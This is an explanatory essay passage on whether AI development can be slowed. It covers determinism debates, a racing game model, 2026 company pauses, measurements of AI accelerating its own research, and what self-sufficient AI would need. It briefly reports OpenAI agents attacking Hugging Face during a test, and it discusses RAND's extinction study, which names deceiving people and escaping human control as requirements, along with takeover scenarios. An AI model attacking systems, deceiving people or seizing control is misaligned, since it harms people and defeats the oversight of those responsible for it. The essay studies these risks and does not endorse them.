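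Mechanize, a start-up that aims at "the full automation of the economy", offers a more conventional kind of determinism. In a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", its founders argued that people discover technologies rather than choose them. In their view, physics limits what anyone can build and in what order, and economic incentives ensure that somebody builds whatever gives a large advantage. They concluded that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same sequence, whatever anyone decides. The history of invention gives this view some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray developed the telephone independently at about the same time, so the world would probably have had telephones without either of them.

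In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago thinks this belief is closer to faith than to a law of history. He accepts that technological forces are powerful but argues that people have steered technology before. His model for AI is renewable energy, an approach in which people who dislike where a technology is heading build a better alternative instead of trying to ban it.

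Another critic, Keller, accepts much of the determinism in *Water Above the Ocean*, and thinks that how a society produces things does much to determine what the society is like. But Keller objects that Mechanize's founders spend a paragraph and a half on the claim that a highly automated world will be very good, and give no evidence for it. It is also possible to believe that technology shapes society and that a society can choose its technology.

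The founders' wish to speed up automation is also in tension with their determinism. If effort can bring a technology forward by five years, its arrival date was never fixed, and an argument about speed depends on that date. They could reply that one determined company can speed up a technology, while delaying it requires every capable company to hold back. That is a good reply, but it replaces their claim that discoveries come in a fixed order with a claim about competition.

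Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the determinist picture leaves out human agency, including the chance that large groups will get better at acting together. He also accuses Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, of forgetting his own earlier arguments. In 2023, Barnett described a future in which AI takes over nearly all economic activity within one to ten years, people retire and cede power, and the AI systems' values drift until the systems stop obeying. He called this outcome very bad but did not think it more than 50 per cent likely, mainly because people could use AI to foresee it and take steps against it. Kulveit complains that the 2025 essay leaves out this possibility and presents full automation as inevitable and desirable.

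Barnett replies that his views have changed less than Kulveit thinks. The 2023 scenario is still his best guess at how things could go wrong, but he objects mainly to a violent takeover and expects a peaceful one to be good or at least neutral. This answers the charge that he reversed his values but doesn't fully answer the one about inevitability, because people who can use AI forecasts to avoid a bad outcome have some control over where technology leads. Barnett could still argue that automation will come regardless and only its political results are open, but that is a weaker claim than saying the future is already written.

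### Technologies that people have held back

Critics of determinism point to cases of restraint. The world has far fewer nuclear weapons than at the peak of the Cold War, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Japan largely closed itself to the outside world in the seventeenth century and managed well for a long time without keeping up with European technology.

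Mechanize's founders reply that these cases either involved little restraint or offered little reward. Nuclear weapons were so much more powerful than the alternatives that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Cloning offers no immediate competitive advantage, so a single generation without it is weak evidence that people could resist a technology that offers one.

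The reply works better for some cases than for others. Critics say that cloning could bring an enormous advantage by producing millions of people with the gifts of the greatest mathematicians. But a company or government that began today would have to wait about 20 years for the clones to grow up, whereas an AI model can earn money within weeks. The Japanese case also favours the accelerationists, because Japan's restraint ended in the 1850s, when better-armed American warships forced the country to open its ports.

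Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for determinists to explain, because the reward for building them was large and countries still limited their arsenals. But countries did so after building the weapons, so the precedent is for managing a dangerous technology rather than doing without it. Restraint is also easier with nuclear weapons, which can serve their purpose without being launched, than with AI, which is useful only when it runs.

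By the founders' own account, a delay can last a generation. If people could postpone superintelligence for as long as they have postponed human cloning, a fast takeover would be impossible. Whether they could depends on how the reward compares with the danger and whether competitors can trust one another.

### A race between two developers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. They compete for a market worth 100 points. If they make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Racing also creates a risk of disaster that would hurt both. Suppose the expected loss from disaster is 20 points each if one developer races and 30 points each if both do. Subtracting these losses gives the following results, with A's first:

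| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, −10 | 20, 20 |

Racing is A's best move whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 70 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and loses 10 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 20 each, although both would have got 50 by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

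Now suppose the danger is greater, with an expected loss of 50 points each if one developer races and 60 if both do. Most of the danger comes from the first developer to race, as it would if a single uncontrolled system could do the damage. The results change:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −40, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, −40 | −10, −10 |

If B holds back, A does better to hold back too, since it gets 50 rather than 40. Racing makes sense for A only if B races, because racing then cuts A's loss from 40 to 10. Neither developer wants a race, but each will start one if it distrusts the other enough. If *q* is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 90*q* − 40 to A, and racing is worth 50*q* − 10. The two are equal when *q* is 0.75, so without any way to check, A should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that B will too.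 Inspectors who could confirm what each side was doing would remove the reason to race.

Racing is inevitable only if developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and not even then if governments or rivals can punish it. A penalty of more than 30 points would make holding back the better choice whatever the other developer did. Early detection can also deter racing. Suppose the points accumulate evenly over time, and B starts racing as soon as it catches A cheating. A then gains from cheating only if B fails to detect it for more than 60 per cent of the race. This assumes that B can catch up, so the deterrent would fail if a lead of a few weeks were decisive.

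Trust is harder with more competitors. If five developers are each 90 per cent sure that any given rival will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four rivals hold back is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴), below the 75 per cent that restraint requires. A developer who welcomed replacement by AI would be more likely to race, because they would see less to lose.

When AI companies say they would slow down together, they are describing the version of the game in which the danger is greater. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, because it gains when rivals hold back. The companies' actions in 2026 are therefore better evidence of which game they are in than their statements.

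### What happened when companies tried to slow down

By mid-August 2026, the most advanced developers seemed to have stopped overtaking one another. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company set no end date and said only that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses applied only to OpenAI, which could end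 them when it chose.

The slogan for a collective slowdown was "pacing the frontier", also the name of an open letter. The letter was not binding and could not slow anyone down by itself, but the phrase spread. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

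They endorsed much less than a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean stopping training or technical progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a product does little to prevent a takeover that starts inside the company that built it. The only firm commitment was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which Sam Altman said OpenAI would match. That promise did not require either company to slow down, so it gave rivals no chance to catch up or pull ahead.

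Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Trump's opposition among the obstacles, along with profit and competition at home and abroad. Both governments treated restraint as something that would help the other side, as players in a prisoner's dilemma would.

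Later in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could build some of the trust that restraint requires. On 29 September, leading American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but it had no legal force. None of these arrangements required a slowdown, so they don't show whether rivals would exploit one.

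Two delays at Anthropic provide clearer evidence. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, rivals did gain. Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei promised to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month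 lead. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and should make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A purely self-interested company in a prisoner's dilemma would not have delayed without a promise from its rivals. Either Anthropic feared the danger more than that model assumes, or it expected to lose little by delaying. Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

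Tech Trenches also doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. A stock-market filing on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, Tech Trenches believes some training was delayed. But a rival deciding whether to hold back would need better evidence.

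Embedded evaluators were supposed to build trust between the companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in but finds that they haven't granted them the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. In the model, restraint can fail through mistrust even when no company wants to race, which helps explain why the limited access matters.

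Benchmark scores give a rough idea of who gained overall. On 19 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by three points and Google's Gemini 4 Neon by four on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Zvi. OpenAI was still in the leading group despite its pauses. No model that outsiders could download and run, as they can with many Chinese models, had reached Fable's level. But these scores don't show how much Anthropic's latest delay will set it back, because the delayed model doesn't exist yet.

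Ya Libnan reports that by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Calls for both had grown louder. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

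Two leading companies delayed their own AI work in 2026, so it is false that nobody can slow AI development at all. But the delays lasted only weeks or months, and each company set its own terms, so they don't show that anyone can stop it for long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that all the relevant countries joined. Unless he answers, it is unclear whether he thinks a pause would fail because some countries wouldn't join or would be a mistake even if they all did.

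Amodei's proposed law would make the wait of 60 to 90 days mandatory and let the government block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies could afford to comply. Chinese competition is a harder problem for anyone who wants a longer delay. If American companies stood still for 90 days with each new generation of AI while Chinese companies carried on, a six-month American lead would disappear after two generations, and a 12-month lead after four. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei therefore wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that Chinese developers would have to slow down too.

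## How fast AI could improve AI

A mandatory wait between AI models, such as Amodei proposes, would matter most if each model did much of the work of building the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme version of that process in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at every intellectual task, would also be better at designing machines. It could design an improved machine, which could design another, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". A sudden and complete replacement of humanity would require something like this.

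An intelligence explosion is not certain, even if AI can improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that one may not follow if useful ideas become harder to find, or if the process depends on something that better AI can't supply.

Today AI helps improve AI through software. A developer can make a language model more capable by training it with more computing power (compute), or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. AI helps with the methods by writing code, running experiments and producing training data. A better method yields a better model, which helps to find the next method, and this cycle doesn't require building new chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore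 doubled about every nine months, mostly through the work of human researchers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Other people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun.

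### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Whether the feedback produces an explosion depends mainly on how fast research gets harder. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles quality twice. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for quality to double once.

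Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| *r* | First three doublings (months) | Time until software is 1,000 times better |
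|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 3 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | 510 years |

With *r* at 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, at which point the formula gives software of infinite quality. The model breaks down well before then. The tenth doubling would take eight days and the twentieth about six hours, far less time than developers now need to train a large model once. The easy improvements would also run out, which would lower *r*, and no program can be infinitely efficient. A value above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates for a while, but it doesn't determine how far progress goes.

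Nobody knows *r* as accurately as the table requires. In 2025 the research group Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argued that feedback could outrun diminishing returns once AI automated AI research. In a later model, Davidson and Houlden let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, the second doubling would take 17 months instead of six, while at 3.6 the whole series of doublings would end in about 15 months. The range is wide partly because compute grew throughout the period the data cover, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from researchers' ideas.

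Cunningham and colleagues study the same question using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself, without extra people or chips, if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. That is about 60 per cent of the required gain, which corresponds loosely to an *r* of 0.6.

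That result is evidence against an explosion already being under way, but it is a weaker guide to the next one or two years. People still led most of the research behind the 9 per cent figure, and the return appears to have been rising. Two of the researchers behind the paper, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

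### Whether thought can replace chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing today's data centres might spend most of their time waiting for results. Increasing the chip supply depends on factories and power stations, so AI that improves only its own software has to manage with roughly the chips that already exist.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Researchers might choose experiments better, learn more from small ones or catch mistakes before running anything. Economists measure such trade-offs by the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces another and low when both are necessary. The following figures come from a standard formula in which thought and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed:

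| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the thought | With 100 times the thought | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (thought replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2 (thought replaces compute well) | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

In the first row, research speed can at most double, however much thinking goes into it. In the second row, research speed has no ceiling but grows only with the square root of the amount of thinking. In that case, doublings get shorter only if *r* is above 2, and the fast case from the earlier table becomes steady progress, with each doubling taking six months.

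People who expect an explosion reply that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling of software quality doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would grow together and the dividing line would return to 1. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so to be useful, experiments may need to grow along with the best models.

A 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who later worked on the Cunningham paper, shows that the same data can support either side of the argument, depending on that detail. They estimated the elasticity from a decade of data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In the basic version of their estimate, thought and compute replaced each other well, but when they allowed for the growing size of leading models, each needed the other.

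Research in 2026 has not settled what would limit AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute as one of several possible limits, alongside data, training compute and human judgement, and do not consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. METR's researchers, who spent 11 weeks that autumn examining Anthropic's internal data, saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But they changed their minds about these limits several times as they received new information, and they had little confidence in their conclusions. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the limits from the public version.

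### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led what. The share of work Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude finished a quarter of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, the research as a whole would go only a third faster.

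Even so, the share has risen quickly. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that forecasters who expect a long wait for human-level AI should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's trend to near-full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first.

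Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are larger but less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

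Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do. His inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the loop's overall effect. The company crosses it when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years used to bring, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR checked that claim against a private version of the report, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*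 (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what current models had shown. Anthropic has abandoned its August position partly on the basis of forecasts it hasn't published.

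The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain.

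*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are treated, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR thinks that Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, using a different method. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which would produce a one-off jump rather than a steeper trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted.

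That answer is fair to METR but doesn't help other readers, who have to trust evidence they can't see. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's result can be partly checked against public data. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

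People could also have caused an acceleration with little help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. But those models arrived in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further change in October 2025. That change coincided with Claude becoming able to write code by itself for hours at a time.

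All these measurements also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. AI may have improved much less at messier work, or it may have improved in ways that the tests miss. METR notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### From twice as fast to an explosion

A doubled pace of research could be a one-time increase to a higher but steady speed, as better laboratory equipment might produce, or the start of an explosion, in which the pace keeps rising. The pace would keep rising if AI did the research and *r* were above 1. One year of data can't distinguish between these cases. METR thinks the speed-up may itself be increasing but has not established that it is.

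Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argues that even a doubling implies something much larger underneath. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
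2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't accelerated, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Cotra thinks this could compound very rapidly, because a better model would multiply researchers' labour again, and a simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. But by her arithmetic, each further step would also be much harder. If compute and methods used to contribute equally to progress, doubling the pace requires methods to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. Doubling it again requires methods to improve at seven times the original rate, which takes 49 times the original labour, even without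 allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI could conceivably supply that much labour, since developers can copy software, but only if they have enough chips to run the copies.

Zvi reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence, Christiano meant AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. He expects automation to increase both the quantity and the quality of AI research labour, and thinks it could compress ten years of progress into one. His view had shifted because of two recent developments, AI's results on research problems in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding. He stressed that the pace had doubled despite whatever diminishing returns and compute shortages already existed.

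Christiano is warning against this outcome. He puts the risk of humans losing control of AI within the year at around 10 per cent, and significantly higher if developers press ahead at full speed. Other specialists have also come to expect faster progress. Shlegeris also gives superintelligence within a year about one chance in three. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026 and said that he had been seriously wrong. Even on their forecasts, superintelligence probably won't arrive within a year, and the forecasts rest on judgement about a process that nobody has seen completed.

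Sceptics expect the feedback loop to weaken over time. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to AI development but predicts progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding agents and compute to a problem also adds waste and repetition. The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument from data in September 2026, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His evidence is two months older than METR's and concerns a different company, so he and METR could both be right.

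The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained acceleration is rare, so people who predict it need strong evidence. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, slow steps to hold back the fast ones and physical limits to intervene. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. The calculation of *r* doesn't capture this difference, because it counts doublings of efficiency rather than of intelligence. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might make software vastly more intelligent or only somewhat better. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, efficiency can accelerate while capabilities do not.

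METR's findings weaken Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence, because some acceleration now seems likely. They do less to answer his other points, which concern how long acceleration can last, but a takeover might not require it to last long. With *r* at 2, five doublings would take 17 months and leave software 32 times better, even if progress then stopped. Christiano could therefore be right to worry about next year even if Thorstad is right that intelligence never grows without limit.

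### Software without factories

If the loop did run fast, existing data centres would hold software that was extremely good at the work it had practised, above all programming, mathematics and AI research. Developers could run many more copies on the same chips or give each copy more time to think. The software's abilities might be narrower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish skill at improving AI from the broad skills that most economic work depends on, and the first could improve quickly while the second improved slowly.

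Even a broad superintelligence would start with the machines that already exist. It could design a better robot in an afternoon, but someone would still have to mine the metal, build the factory and assemble the robot. Until then, its data centres would depend on human crews to repair the power grid.

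## What machines would need to survive without people

If every human died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations or repair the lines, and AI would soon stop working. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI self-sufficient when it and its infrastructure (chips, power stations, factories and robots) could keep making more copies of it indefinitely with no human alive.

Completely replacing humanity requires self-sufficient AI almost by definition, since AI that relies on human workers hasn't replaced them. AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself. Self-sufficiency also matters to successionists such as Dan Faggella, who wants AI to carry consciousness onward. AI couldn't do that if it broke down a few weeks after the last human died.

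Self-sufficient AI would have to repair and eventually replace everything it runs on, and also expand. At first it could make its software more efficient to fit more copies of itself onto the same chips. Once those efficiency gains ran out, it would need new chips, buildings and power. Over longer periods, Cotra adds, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with its own pollution and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

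The definition depends on which machines exist as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might have the skill to run a power station through robots, but if people were still doing that work when they died, the robots might not exist.

### From quartz to a working data centre

A simplified version of the chain looks like this:

| Stage | What has to happen | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|
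| Minerals | Mines extract very pure quartz, metals and fuel | Crews at each mine do the jobs that its machines can't |
| Chips | Plants turn quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them | Technicians adjust and repair the machines |
| Transport | Vehicles carry materials and parts between sites | People load, unload and do much of the driving |
| Data centres | Builders put up the halls and fill them with servers | Staff install equipment and replace failed servers |
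| Power and networks | Power stations and cables keep the servers running and connected | Workers climb poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to mend lines |
| Robots | Factories build the machines that would take over all these jobs | Workers do the fiddly assembly and most repairs |

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how soon machines could do all this. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years. In an earlier essay, he pointed out that few if any robots had the agility to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers.

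The real chain is much longer, because every machine in it has parts whose suppliers need machines of their own. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, doubted that anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. A small firm far up the supply chain may have little incentive to automate, even though a chip plant has a strong one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text, and she thinks robots could learn physical skills in the same way. She would still like someone to map the whole chain and record what people and robots each do in it.

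### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation arrived at the same requirement by asking how AI could kill everyone. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they set aside whether AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

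They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could get them made without anyone noticing.

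According to RAND, AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study on the last requirement, saying that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", leaving nothing to pursue the survivors.

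The team judged that it would be immensely difficult, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. It could not rule out the pathogen scenario. It also considered the greenhouse gases an extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute to that plan. Vermeer recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics, and he opposes shutting down AI development.

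The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, replies that RAND studied the wrong sequence of events. It argues that AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, for example, had nine million people and surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. This is a good reason not to be reassured by RAND's result, but it doesn't help the case for a fast replacement, because an AI that took control first would still need human workers until its robots could do their jobs.

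### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Lee bases his forecast largely on watching robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the delivery company Starship was using wheeled robots to bring people lunch. The robots seemed to need no further breakthrough, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits held them back. He thinks that once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years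 to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology is good enough, because AI companies are eager to automate and could take over slow suppliers. She also thinks radically new technology, such as microscopic self-copying machines, might make humanoid robots unnecessary.

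Her record suggests she doesn't tend to exaggerate progress in software. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March 2026 that AI was already starting to meet predictions she had made in January. But she could still be too optimistic about mining.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor. If so, an intelligence explosion in data centres could quickly make existing robots far more useful. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. He can imagine AI being intelligent enough to sustain itself within ten years but having too few suitable bodies to do so.

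Factory experience in 2026 gives Cotra some support. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese wheel-bearing workshop where humanoid robots could not at first hold parts steadily, but became reliable after about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice, as engineers adjusted the grip force and algorithms. General AI models are also proving useful for controlling robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's Astra, which was not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint with a robotic arm.

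IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* noted in 2025 that much of the industry expected rapid progress in AI to produce multipurpose robots, but that it was unclear how or when this would happen. Better software can't make a motor last longer, and a robot's usefulness also depends on its battery life, reliability and safety.

### Hands and touch

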